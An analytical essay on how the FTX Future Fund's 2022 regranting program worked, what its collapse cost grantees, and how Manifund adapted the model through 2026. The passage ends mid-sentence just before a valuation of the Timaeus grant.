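# The FTX Future Fund's regranting program and how it shaped Manifund's

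## How the Future Fund's regranting worked in 2022

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed mostly by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave more than a hundred people budgets for grants to projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future. Many of those projects were in AI safety, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. The fund ended when Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November. In mid-2023 Manifund, a small American nonprofit, started a program on the same model with about $2 million.

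Both programs grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing catastrophe, is a key moral priority. The argument relies heavily on how many people could live in the future. In a tweet included in Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, Bankman-Fried reasoned that billions of people are alive now, but trillions could live great lives later if the present generation leaves a better world behind.

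Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX after working as a trader. He had gone into finance to "earn to give", or make as much money as possible and donate it, and estimates at one point put his fortune above $22 billion (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*).

The Future Fund, part of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, opened on 28 February 2022 with a team of four. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to give away at least $100 million that year, and as much as $1 billion if the team found enough worth funding. Four people couldn't look closely at that many projects, so the team's main goal for 2022 was to test ways of giving that could grow very large without taking much of their own time. Regranting was one of the first two they tried.

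### What regranting is

In regranting, a donor or fund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, and largely defers to their choice of grants. Regrantors usually do this alongside another job. A regrant is a single grant or investment that the fund makes on a regrantor's recommendation.

The case for regranting is mostly about local knowledge. A large funder hears about projects that apply to it or that its staff already know, while someone working in a field may also know a colleague who might change jobs if offered a year's salary, or an idea nobody has yet turned into a proposal. The fund hoped regrantors would use this knowledge to start projects its own staff would never have heard of.

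The Future Fund made grants in two other ways during the same months, which differed from regranting in who found the projects and who judged them. In its open call, anyone could apply for money, and the staff and their advisers judged the applications. The call lasted three weeks and drew over 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69. In staff-led grantmaking, the staff both found the projects and decided whether to fund them. In regranting, people who did not work for the fund found the projects and did most of the judging, while the staff kept a veto.

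The fund also had more than 50 grant recommenders. They had no budgets of their own, but they could recommend grants through a fast form, and the staff gave their recommendations some deference. The fund wanted to try several versions of the program at once, and it assigned people to them partly at random.

### From invitation to payment

The program began with a pilot of about 20 people in late February and grew to more than 100 regrantors in early April. Some came from the team's existing networks, and others came through a public form where people could nominate themselves or others. In the post that launched the program, the FTX Future Fund asked for people with grant ideas that its staff would probably miss, and leaned toward those who did not already have easy access to money. It warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would not get a budget. It did not publish the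 list of regrantors.

The random element had a social purpose as well as an experimental one. Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, wrote in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022) that it made selection fairer and lowered the "expressive stakes", presumably meaning how much an invitation seemed to reveal about a person's standing. Funders, applicants and friends in this community are often the same people, so not being invited can feel like a personal judgment, but less so when selection is partly random. The post responded to complaints from May of that year that the fund was spending too fast and with too little oversight. Beckstead wrote that the team had designed the core of the program in early January and spent much of the time until April talking to people it might affect and adjusting it to reduce the risks.

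Each regrantor received a discretionary budget, which was in effect a limit on how much they could recommend with a strong presumption of approval. The money stayed with the fund. The launch post gave the usual minimum as $250,000, but in practice budgets ran from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more people near the bottom of the range than the top.

The fund gave regrantors some basic written guidance and expected them to come up with their own ideas, handle all communication with recipients and answer for the quality of their own work. Regrantors were not employees and could not speak for the fund. The fund mainly wanted to support new things, so it told them it was less likely to approve money for organizations that EA funders already routinely supported.

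When a regrantor sent in a recommendation, the staff screened it. Beckstead described the usual path of a grant at the fund as follows:

1. A staff member or a regrantor recommends it.
2. A staff member checks it for red flags. If there are any, colleagues discuss them in a dedicated chat channel, where they consider legal and publicity risks, interference with other EA funders' work, harm to the community and other possible damage.
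3. Technical experts review it, if the subject calls for them.
4. A second staff member endorses it.
5. Someone reviews it independently and signs it off.

The process for regrants was lighter. The staff looked mainly for ways a grant could do harm, and any advice they gave on improving it was optional. They also checked for conflicts of interest and for fit with the foundation's charitable purpose and tax-exempt status. They deliberately let mediocre projects pass, because judging the merits of every regrant again would have put them back to running an open call.

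The fund usually approved a regrant within 72 hours and then arranged the payment itself. Its best example of why speed matters is Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor came across Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, thought it was promising, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full time. Leach also had an offer from a law firm that he had to answer soon. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he accepted $175,000 for research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The open call took roughly two weeks for most applications, which was quick for philanthropy but might well have been too slow for Leach. This is a single case that the fund chose itself, and a regrantor would have had to find the paper however fast the approval was.

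The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grantmaking. Part of their pay depended on whether the fund later independently chose to support a project they had seeded. This is a sensible way to reward good scouting, though it also rewards guessing what the staff will like. The pay for volume encouraged regrantors to spend, as did budgets that expired after about six months. The most active regrantors had a further incentive, because the fund topped up the budgets of those who had used theirs well.

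### The first 168 regrants

Nearly all the known figures on the program come from *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, out of more than $100 million the fund had set aside for the trial. The full program had then run for about ten weeks of its planned six months, so spending was slightly behind an even pace.

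| Channel, to mid-June 2022 | Grants | Total | Grants of $500,000 or more | Grants in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 11 ($23M) | 60 ($11M) |
| Open call | 69 | about $26M | 14 ($15M) | 15 ($5M) |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 16 ($71M) | 1 ($5M) |

Regranting accounted for almost two-thirds of the Future Fund's grants but less than a quarter of the money it granted. Regranting's share was much larger in AI, where regrantors made 60 of the 76 grants and accounted for more than half of the $20 million granted. Staff made only one AI grant on their own initiative.

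The average regrant was about $185,000, but almost none were close to that size. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more totaled about $23 million, roughly three-quarters of the money. Another 110 grants of under $50,000 totaled about $2 million, an average of some $18,000 each. The remaining 47 totaled $7 million.

The program backed organizations, in amounts typical of an ordinary foundation, and also paid individuals to learn something or change direction. The largest grant to an organization was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model. Another $2 million launched the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, and $1 million went as an investment to Manifold Markets, the prediction market company from which Manifund later grew. Among the grants to individuals, more than 20, of $3,000 to $20,000 each, let university students spend a summer on research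 or study, mostly in AI safety. One researcher received $37,500 for work on AI safety and another $42,600 for salary and computing. A $10,000 grant can take a central staff nearly as long to consider as a much larger one, but the Future Fund's staff had little to do beyond screening these grants.

Activity among the regrantors was just as lopsided. More than half had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. If there were slightly over a hundred regrantors, perhaps fifty people made all 168 grants. Some of the others may have been waiting for a good idea, which a fund should want, but a part-time role with no deadline before the autumn is also easy to neglect.

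### How the fund judged it

Regranting was the method the team was "currently most excited about", and they expected it to continue in some form. They assessed it on seven outcomes that had interested them. It did better than they had expected on four: finding projects they had not known of, avoiding waste, avoiding harmful grants, and avoiding quarrels over who had been picked. They saw promising signs on launching new projects and bringing in new people, but thought it was too early to tell. The program took about as much of their own time as they had expected.

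Beckstead and colleagues thought that a majority of the regrants were opportunities they would not otherwise have known about. They also estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without giving the regrantor any special deference. If both are right, regrantors were valuable to the fund chiefly for finding projects, and deferring to their judgment changed the outcome for only about a fifth of the money, or some $6 million.

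But the 80% figure is a share of dollars, and eleven grants made up three-quarters of the dollars. The staff could have agreed with nearly all of those, doubted most of the 110 small ones, and still reached roughly 80%. The figure therefore gives very little information about the small grants to students and career-changers, where a regrantor's personal knowledge of the recipient probably mattered most.

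The team reported that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and they expected the ratio to improve because much of the time had gone into designing the program. But regranting saves staff time partly by handing the work to other people. The team also estimated that the fund's other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time as the open call did, and Dominik Peters, commenting under the update, asked whether this counted the regrantors' hours. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a fair comparison would be hard either way, because an open call also takes a great deal of applicants' time. The open call drew over 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants, so most of that time went into applications that weren't funded. Nobody published the hours, so I can't usefully guess how the two approaches compare.

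Part of regranting's advantage may also have come from the way the fund ran the open call. The team had hoped the call would attract founders from outside their circles and was disappointed to hear mostly from people already in EA or working on the fund's topics. Another commenter pointed out that three weeks is very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to hear of the fund and work out a fundable plan.

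These were all early assessments by the people who had designed the program and approved the grants, and most of the funded work had barely begun. The team acknowledged that some grants might look poor in retrospect and that their screening might have stopped some good ones. They planned to run the trial until October and then review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically. The partly random selection could have helped with that review. Parker Whitfill, also commenting on the update, compared it to economists' use of the random assignment of judges to court cases, and suggested that the fund could learn which traits in a grantmaker lead to better grants.

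That review seems never to have come out. FTX collapsed in early November, and the fund's team resigned on the 10th (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). By mid-December the fund's website was offline (vipulnaik, 2022, *FTX Future Fund's website is down, ftx.tghp.co.uk still seems to work*).

### The missing total

The fund does not appear to have published a final figure for regranting either. When Manifund announced its own program in 2023, it wrote that the Future Fund had "ended up distributing ~$100m" over the six months of its regranting. That figure is doubtful because the Future Fund's own figure of more than $100 million was for money set aside. The last known total that regrantors had given was $31 million, as of mid-June.

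The $100 million figure is hard to believe given the fund's later totals. Kahn reported that the fund had awarded a total of $160 million by 1 September. The open call and staff-led grants already came to about $99 million by mid-June. If the September total covered all three channels, as the June one did, regrantors had placed at most about $61 million by then, and that much only if the staff made no other grants all summer, which is unlikely. To reach $100 million, regrantors would have had to place at least $39 million more in the last weeks before the collapse, compared with $31 million in the program's first three and a half months.

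In December 2022, a forum user, Marcus Abramovitch, replied to *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (Smith, 2022) with a total of $132,745,920 for the fund's published grants. He gave no separate sum for regrants, so his count doesn't show how much the regrantors gave. His total is also well below the September figure of $160 million, so either the public lists were incomplete or he did not count all of them. Manifund most likely mistook the regranting budget for the amount spent. The difference matters when comparing the two programs, because Manifund's first $2 million was about a fiftieth of the Future Fund's regranting budget but about a fifteenth of what its regrantors are known to have given.

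## The funding gap after FTX and the start of Manifund's program

FTX collapsed in little more than a week. In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, FTX's sister trading firm, held too much of its wealth in a token that FTX had issued. Reynolds reported that Bankman-Fried's fortune soon fell by nearly 94%. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the day after the Future Fund's team resigned. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

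In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants and doubted the legitimacy of the business that had funded the grants. They expected many committed grants to go unpaid.

The "funding gap" that followed is easier to understand as four losses than as one sum: grants the fund had promised but never paid, grants it had paid that the bankrupt estate might reclaim, the giving people expected in later years, and the time applicants lost as the remaining funders slowed down.

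### Promises the fund never paid

The usual figure for grants promised but not paid is $90 million. It comes from one anonymous "person familiar with the matter" in a December 2022 news story, which the trade publication Financial Advisor ran as *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. There seems to be no better number, since neither the team nor the estate published a list of unpaid grants.

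The $90 million figure is plausible but high. It would be more than half of the $160 million the fund had awarded by September, and the fund was known for paying quickly. Payment by installments could explain it. Fortune (2022) reported that when the money stopped, the newsroom ProPublica was still expecting payments in April 2023 and April 2024 on a grant from a different Bankman-Fried charity. If the Future Fund paid its largest grants the same way, a fairly small number of organizations may account for most of the $90 million.

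Not receiving even a modest promised grant could change a person's plans. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that a PhD candidate told Reuters he had to leave his program in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge because his money never came.

Other funders made emergency offers within days. The first was Nonlinear, a small EA organization, which on 13 November offered grantees up to $10,000 each to tide them over, through a form that took less than ten minutes to fill in (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*).

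Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, followed on the 16th. It invited applications from people who had never received their grant money, and from people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, it said that staff would judge each project much as they judged any other, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and might turn down a sizeable fraction. Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. It listed its grants to organizations separately, so the total for the rescue is unknown.

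The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, doubled its budgets for rapid grants, but it could fund only charities and projects hosted by charities. A commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation (rapid) grant budgets* understood that the extra money came out of the fund's next regular round.

Individuals therefore had the fewest funding options. SFF could rarely help them, Nonlinear's grants were small, and Open Philanthropy had a great many applications to review. Regranting had also been unusually good at reaching individuals.

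### Grants the estate could reclaim

Grantees who had already been paid could face a clawback, a bankrupt estate's legal demand for the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy. The Deep Dive described a rule covering payments in the last 90 days, but American law also lets an estate recover gifts made up to two years before the filing if the giver was insolvent at the time. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two-year window.

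In early 2023 FTX's new managers asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of February. Some researchers tried to repay their grants before anyone ordered them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters' reporting. Others did not know whether they could safely spend the money they had in the bank.

A commenter asked Open Philanthropy to insure grantees against clawbacks, and a staff member replied that the organization didn't expect to. Another commenter pointed out that a creditor is more likely to sue someone who has an insurer to pay the bill.

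The best figure for what the estate recovered is about $70 million, from a court-appointed examiner's report in 2024. FTX's lawyers had collected it from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. They worked from a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX and its related companies, starting with the largest, and decided that the smallest weren't worth the cost of pursuing. Molly, in *FTX Examiner Report*, added that many people with grants under $50,000 had still received demand letters. The $70 million covers all of FTX's charitable giving, so the Future Fund's share of it is unclear.

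The terms varied:

- Effective Ventures, the legal home of several central EA organizations, repaid $26,786,503. That was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*.
- BERI, a charity that supports university research groups, also returned all its FTX money.
- GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary. The estate asked each of them to repay half, less costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024.

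Most of the remaining risk ended in November 2024, when the estate's two years to file claims ran out. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a grantee should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them (a demand letter doesn't count) or they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. Grantees outside the United States may be less certain. One in New Zealand commented that he would wait out that country's six-year limit, although he thought the risk mostly hypothetical. Another commenter, whose grant had probably always been too small to pursue, gave the whole amount to global health and poverty charities once the deadline passed.

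### The giving people had expected

The largest loss, and the hardest to measure, was the money the fund would have given in later years. At the pace of its first six months, it would have given about $320 million a year. Longtermist projects had therefore lost a funder about half the size of Open Philanthropy, which gave a little over $650 million in 2022 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Much of Bankman-Fried's fortune turned out to be illusory or to belong to his customers, so this was a loss only relative to what people had planned for. However, they had already hired staff and left jobs based on those plans.

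FTX's collapse was only one cause of the squeeze. Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value during 2022, mainly because the stock market fell. Those assets had no exposure to FTX, so funding would have tightened somewhat even without the collapse.

Open Philanthropy then had to decide how much to raise its standard for grants. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made over the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-associated funders, and sorted them into tiers. They compared the cost of funding each tier with what they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. Only about 40% of its past longtermist spending would clearly have met the new standard, or about 70% counting grants that now needed special conditions.

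Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* forecast that its longtermist giving would stay flat or rise, so these percentages do not represent a budget cut. More projects were now competing for the money, and many that would have met the funding bar in early 2022 no longer did.

### Slower decisions

Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments from November 2022 until around the turn of the year while it worked out the new standard. Its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* described exceptions for urgent, strong applications, especially small ones. The organization kept its existing commitments.

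The delays at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) probably mattered more to individuals. The LTFF made small grants, mostly on the judgment of people who did other work in the field. Its former chair recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the collapse brought more applications and made each decision harder, since rejected applicants now had fewer other sources of funding. At least one of the fund's managers was also overwhelmed by the aftermath.

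Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the LTFF's median response time was 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, the best available figure for the fund's speed. It is a poor measure of how much the collapse slowed the fund, because ten of those sixteen months came before it. The Future Fund had usually approved a regrant within 72 hours, a difference that someone choosing between a job offer and an independent project would have noticed.

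### From the Future Fund to Manifund

Manifund's links to the Future Fund go back to March 2022, when Manifold Markets was looking for its first investors. Linchuan Zhang, a Future Fund regrantor, had reviewed Manifold's earlier application to the LTFF. He offered $250,000 to start the company's seed round, and another $750,000 if it could raise the same amount elsewhere. This became the $1 million investment on the Future Fund's list of regrants, for which Alameda received equity.

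Manifold's users bet with play money, and the company also asked the Future Fund for a grant that would let users turn this money into donations to charities. The fund approved $500,000 that spring, after about eight weeks instead of its usual two. To receive the grant, Manifold set up a charity called Manifold for Charity, which later became Manifund.

The charity got its grants website in early 2023. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted to test impact certificates, in which investors buy shares in a charitable project and get paid if it later wins a prize. Austin Chen, a founder of Manifold, and Rachel Weinberg built the site in under two weeks for a round of small forecasting grants with $30,000 in prizes. Then they had to wait months for the projects to finish.

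During that lull, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had signed the Future Fund's resignation letter, asked whether Manifund would run regranting on the fund's model. In May 2023, he put Chen and Weinberg in touch with a donor known publicly only as "D", who had liked the Future Fund's setup and wanted to give $1.5 million through regrantors that year. Manifund already had a charity, a website and a way of paying people. Its founders had benefited from regranting themselves and had recently experienced the long waits at other funders. In its review of 2023, Manifund gives those waits as a main reason for starting the program.

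D's donation paid for the larger regranting budgets, and Manifund added about $400,000 for smaller ones, mostly from an unrestricted SFF grant. None of the money for regrants came from FTX.

By mid-2023, Manifund had spent only about $120,000 of the Future Fund's $500,000, all on the charity program the grant was for. The team found the ethics of using the rest "somewhat thorny" and hoped to raise money elsewhere, but did not rule out spending it on something else. At the end of 2023, the charity program was still running, with donations capped at $10,000 a month. At that rate, the money left in mid-2023 would have lasted about three years. There seems to be no public record of what happened to it after that, or of whether the FTX estate asked for it back.

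The Future Fund made the first large investment in Manifund's parent company, was the reason Manifund became a charity, and provided the model for its regranting program. It did not supply the money Manifund regranted.

### How much of the gap Manifund filled

Manifund filled almost none of the funding gap in dollar terms. Its roughly $2 million in 2023 was about 2% of the reported $90 million in unpaid promises, which were only part of the gap. The program also wasn't a rescue for stranded grantees. It opened more than half a year after the collapse, long after the emergency offers had ended and after Open Philanthropy had resumed normal grantmaking.

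Manifund was still a substantial addition compared with other sources of small grants. The LTFF paid out $12.16 million over sixteen months, or about $9 million a year, and Manifund's grants in its first, partial year came to more than a fifth of that annual total. The average grant at each was about $37,000. Researchers who needed a few months' salary could now also apply to Manifund, which aimed to decide quickly.

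Manifund also had a different reason for using regranting. It adopted the method when money was scarce, and acknowledged that regranting's ability to handle very large sums, a clear advantage for the Future Fund, mattered less to it. Manifund wanted speed and local knowledge from its regrantors.

Like the Future Fund, Manifund was vulnerable because it relied heavily on a single donor. D supplied about three-quarters of the original regranting money. Manifund asked Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants for more, but neither gave any, and few members of the public gave to regrantors' budgets.

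### Funding in 2026

By 2026 the funding shortage looked quite different. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made a single $160 million grant to the AI safety organization Resolution, as much as the Future Fund had awarded in total by September 2022.

Much more money may come from people who have grown rich at AI companies. EA Funds, the organization that housed the LTFF, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. The estimate covers all philanthropy, but Ransohoff expects much of the early money to fund efforts to make the transition to advanced AI go well. EA Funds thinks the field will then be short of organizations able to use the money.

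Counting on such sums would be unwise. People also made plans in 2022 around a fortune that depended on the value of one young company. AI wealth is spread across more people and companies, and nobody has suggested that it rests on fraud, but much of it still depends on share prices in one industry.

The LTFF closed in 2026, having made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers explained that they had other work that seemed more valuable, and that many newer funders now made similar grants. Some of the grants the manager had been most excited about, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, had also created legal and reputational trouble for the fund's host. The fund did not close for lack of money. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which also backed work on AI and other emerging risks, was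 closing at about the same time, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

About a quarter of the LTFF's remaining money went to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and opened with about $1 million. It takes applications at any time and expects most grants to be under $150,000. Most of the rest was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new program that planned to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round and run further rounds about every three months. Its donors choose which evaluators to defer to and how much, so like regranting, it is based on trusting particular people's judgment.

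Manifund has grown far less than the field around it. Its regranting budgets since 2023 total $5.2 million, including $2 million that 13 regrantors gave away in 2025. Manifund hoped to raise $5 million for 2026 and argued that regrantors could start the new projects that incoming donors will need. It also planned to ask regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets, since many of them now have money to give.

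## What Manifund kept and changed in handing out budgets

Manifund kept the core of the Future Fund's scheme almost unchanged. Each regrantor had their own budget, one person decided on each grant, and staff, rather than a committee, screened the grants. Manifund initially expected a grant to take less than two weeks once the regrantor and recipient had talked. Manifund (2025) later reported that the fastest grants took under a week.

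Both programs also tended to favor new projects and regrantors who couldn't easily get money elsewhere. Chen thought Manifund might even prefer people with little grantmaking experience, since senior grantmakers could probably find the money anyway.

Manifund modeled its regranting program mainly on the Future Fund's, but it also credits Fast Grants, which funded Covid research very quickly in 2020, and the speculation grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), about 40 people now each hold a speculation grant budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and approve grants outside SFF's slower main round. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million, so SFF now runs a much larger program of this kind than Manifund does.

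The two programs differed mostly in who supplied the money, who chose the regrantors, and what regrantors got for their work.

| | Future Fund, 2022 | Manifund, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | FTX Foundation | Mainly one anonymous donor, but open to anyone |
| Who chose regrantors | Staff, partly at random | The donor for large budgets, staff for small ones |
| Regrantors | More than 100 | 16 |
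| Budget | $100,000 to a few million dollars | About $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Pay | By volume and quality of grants | None |
| Public applications | Separate open call, judged by staff | Posted online for regrantors and the public to fund |

Chen explained in the comments on Manifund's launch post why regrantors weren't paid. The team had debated paying by the grant, by the hour or by commission, and he suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad. They decided to start with volunteers and return to the question later, but there is no sign that Manifund has paid regrantors since. Dropping pay removed the reward for making a lot of grants, but it also removed the better half of the Future Fund's scheme, the bonus for finding projects that the host later chose to support.

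Opening the program to any donor made less difference than Manifund had hoped. Donors could add to the budget of any regrantor on the site, and those with $100,000 or more to give could nominate new regrantors, though Manifund gives donors no veto over regrantors' grants. The team expected regrantors who made good grants to attract donations, but very few came. About forty individuals gave $95,000 through the site in 2023, nearly all of it to specific projects. Perhaps donors who can read about a project and fund it directly see little need for an intermediary.

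Those donors chose from 150 projects posted on the site that year. Regrantors also found projects in the listings that they would otherwise have missed. But staff had to keep screening applications, many of them unpromising, and regrantors generally preferred to spend their budgets on projects they had started themselves.

### The first year

In 2023, five large regrantors nominated by the donor shared $1.4 million, and eleven small ones picked by Manifund's staff shared $400,000. The staff chose some of the eleven through an application form, and deliberately took a chance on people with little or no record of making grants.

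Manifund counted 11 grants that the small regrantors had initiated and 41 that they had supported, against 5 and 15 for the large regrantors, who had three and a half times the money. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, was an exception among the large regrantors. He made nine grants, and Manifund raised his budget. Aschenbrenner, another of the five large regrantors, gave $400,000 to a single set of research projects that Ethan Perez was supervising, to cover computing and other costs. He gave half at first and the rest two months later, after seeing progress.

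Manifund's explanation for the others was that the donor had picked accomplished people who were very busy, and that $400,000 wasn't enough to justify much of their time. The second reason is hard to believe, because the small regrantors had about an eighth as much each and were more active. The Future Fund had also offered larger budgets and paid regrantors for the work, yet many were still idle. Busyness fits both cases better than budget size.

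Much of the large regrantors' pool looked likely to go unspent until the last couple of weeks of 2023, when three of them sent in a run of recommendations and the money went out. Some of the Future Fund's idle regrantors might also have made grants just before their budgets expired, so the count from mid-June 2022 probably overstates how many would never have made one.

The rush exposed a weakness in how Manifund had set the budgets, which could add up to more than the money available. The five large budgets, of up to $400,000 each, could total $2 million against a pool of $1.4 million, and the eleven small ones, of $50,000 each, totaled $550,000 against a pool of $400,000. With the small budgets, at least, Manifund had allowed for some people to drop out or do little. This is a reasonable way to keep money from going unused, but it fails if everyone spends at once. When the late recommendations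 came in, the large regrantors had offered more money than Manifund had, so it turned down two grants that it would have approved at another time. Both recipients may already have been counting on the money. Manifund apologized to them and concluded that a fixed expiry date had encouraged people to wait.

The donor's own verdict, at a review in September, was that the grants were somewhat better than expected.

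### What one small regrantor learned

Joel Becker became a small regrantor in the second half of 2023 (his own account gives the year as 2022, but the program did not exist then) and divided about $50,000 among eight projects. He had expected his unusually large professional network to be his advantage, but only one of the eight grants came from asking people in it for suggestions. One more came from something he already knew privately.

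He wasn't sure why. He had met fewer people in person that year than usual, and the people he asked didn't usually look for new opportunities. A share of $50,000 is also too little to start an organization, so nobody brought him ideas of that size.

This counts against the usual case for regranting, which relies on regrantors' networks. But Becker was useful in another way, by getting people to ask for money. Three of his recipients applied only because of him. One was Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, who was unsure whether to ask an AI company for a desk and access to its models. Becker gave him $7,200, enough to spend five weeks on research instead of job applications. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million, according to Manifund.

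Becker also expected a regrantor's grants to get worse more quickly than a central fund's as the budget grew, because one person comes across only so many good projects. He therefore expected the first few grants to give too favorable an impression of the regrantor. If he is right, a program should give many people modest budgets, but the 2023 program put most of its money into five large ones.

### Who controlled the money

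After FTX collapsed, some people in EA argued that regranting had let regrantors advise on grants but not control them. A staff of about five could refuse any grant, and the foundation's board could presumably overrule the staff. One of the Future Fund's grant recommenders reported that the staff had approved 11 of 21 recommendations, which made up 32% of the money requested.

Regrantors had a stronger position because the staff favored their recommendations by default. But one person a regrantor approached about a grant got the impression that the regrantor was mostly trying to guess what the staff would accept.

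A former Future Fund regrantor took nearly the opposite view, calling the program EA's biggest push ever to decentralize funding. He admitted he was biased, and added that the use of stolen money made the program unacceptable anyway. Another forum user replied that a few people had still decided that nearly all the money would go to longtermist work.

The critics were right about formal authority, though a tax-exempt charity has to keep some of it because it must answer for where its money goes. More than a hundred people looked for projects instead of a handful, so the former regrantor was right about who got to look. How much this wider search decentralized decisions depends on how often the staff and the regrantors disagreed. The staff's 80% estimate suggests they didn't disagree often, at least over the larger grants.

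The same objection applies to Manifund, which can veto any grant for any reason, though it expects to defer to regrantors in most cases. The two refusals it described in 2023 were for lack of money. The donor's choice of regrantors mattered more than the veto, because the five people the donor nominated held 78% of the pool. Regrantors could support any cause, but people chosen for their knowledge of AI safety will mostly fund AI safety. About three-quarters of the money Manifund sent out that year went to technical AI safety work.

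Commenters on the launch post also complained that the first regrantors came from too few places. Weinberg agreed that the group was heavily American and centered on the San Francisco Bay Area, and said this was because the team knew people there. One regrantor who lived in Latin America replied that where regrantors lived had almost no effect on which projects to fund, and that variety in knowledge and approaches was what mattered.

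Regrantors used their freedom in the 2025 program. Gavin Leech gave $97,000 toward a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, and others made small grants for videos on free speech in Britain and for work on organ donation. A committee focused on AI safety would probably have turned down the free speech and organ donation grants.

### From 2025 to the plan for 2026

For 2025 Manifund raised $2.25 million and offered budgets of $100,000 or more. In line with the lessons of 2023, it now looked for people with time to spare, ideally at least five hours a month, and mostly avoided professional grantmakers.

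The 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in the year or so to mid-2026. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists only about $100,000 in grants from the last two months, which suggests that the year-end problem went away. Activity was still very uneven. Chen, Ryan Kidd (who runs a training program for AI safety researchers) and Neel Nanda (a researcher at Google DeepMind) together made 90 of the 146 grants. Nanda and Becker together gave about 40% of the money. Three of the ten regrantors Manifund initially announced aren't on the list, perhaps because they withdrew.

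Some of the larger grants also didn't fit the aim of finding small, unknown projects. Four regrantors together gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue and was already well known in the field. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that Lightcone wasn't the kind of project he had meant to fund, but gave it about half of his remaining budget. Two of the others pointed out that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders, which is a fair reason for a regrantor to fund it.

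Manifund's plan for 2026 has a target of $2 million to $5 million. At the upper end, 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. At the lower end, the fundraising post proposes $100,000 each for 10 to 15 people, while Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) lists 34 people to whom Manifund would like to give $50,000 each. The second version fits better with Becker's worry about scale. It also relaxes the previous year's rules by welcoming busy people and professional grantmakers, on the grounds that both come across projects they can't fund in their day jobs.

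In a larger change, Manifund asks regrantors at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets. Its *Why self-fund your regranting* also invites anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 to join as a fully self-funded regrantor. Manifund would handle the contracts and payments, including grants to individuals and investments in companies, which many charitable giving accounts don't allow. The control objection mostly doesn't apply here, because the person choosing the grants is also the donor. But self-funding also removes much of what made this regranting, since the Future Fund gave money to people who had ideas but no funds, while a self-funded regrantor is a donor using a good payment service.

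### What the Timaeus grant was worth

Manifund's main evidence that regranting works is one grant from August 2023. Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch gave about $143,000 to a small team that became Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. Hubinger had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland, and so knew more about him than most funders could. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

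Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values the grant as if it had been an investment in a startup:

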